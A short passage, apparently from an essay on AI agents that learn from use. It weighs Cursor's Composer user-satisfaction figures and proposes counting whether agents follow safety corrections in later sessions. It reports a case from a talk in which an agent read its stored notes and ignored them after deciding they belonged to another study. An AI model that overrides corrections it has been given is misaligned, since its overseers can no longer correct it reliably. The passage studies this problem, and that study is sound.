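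Some evidence suggests that learning from use improves ordinary performance. daily.dev reports that after Cursor trained Composer on user interactions, its edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But these figures measure programmers' satisfaction, and CodeBot also satisfied its users. Better evidence would come from giving agents a safety correction and counting how often they follow it in later sessions, including when it is inconvenient.

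An agent's other beliefs can also override a correction stored as a note. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) describes an agent working on a series of medical studies with a notepad full of useful findings. The agent read the relevant notes but ignored them because it decided they belonged to a different study.
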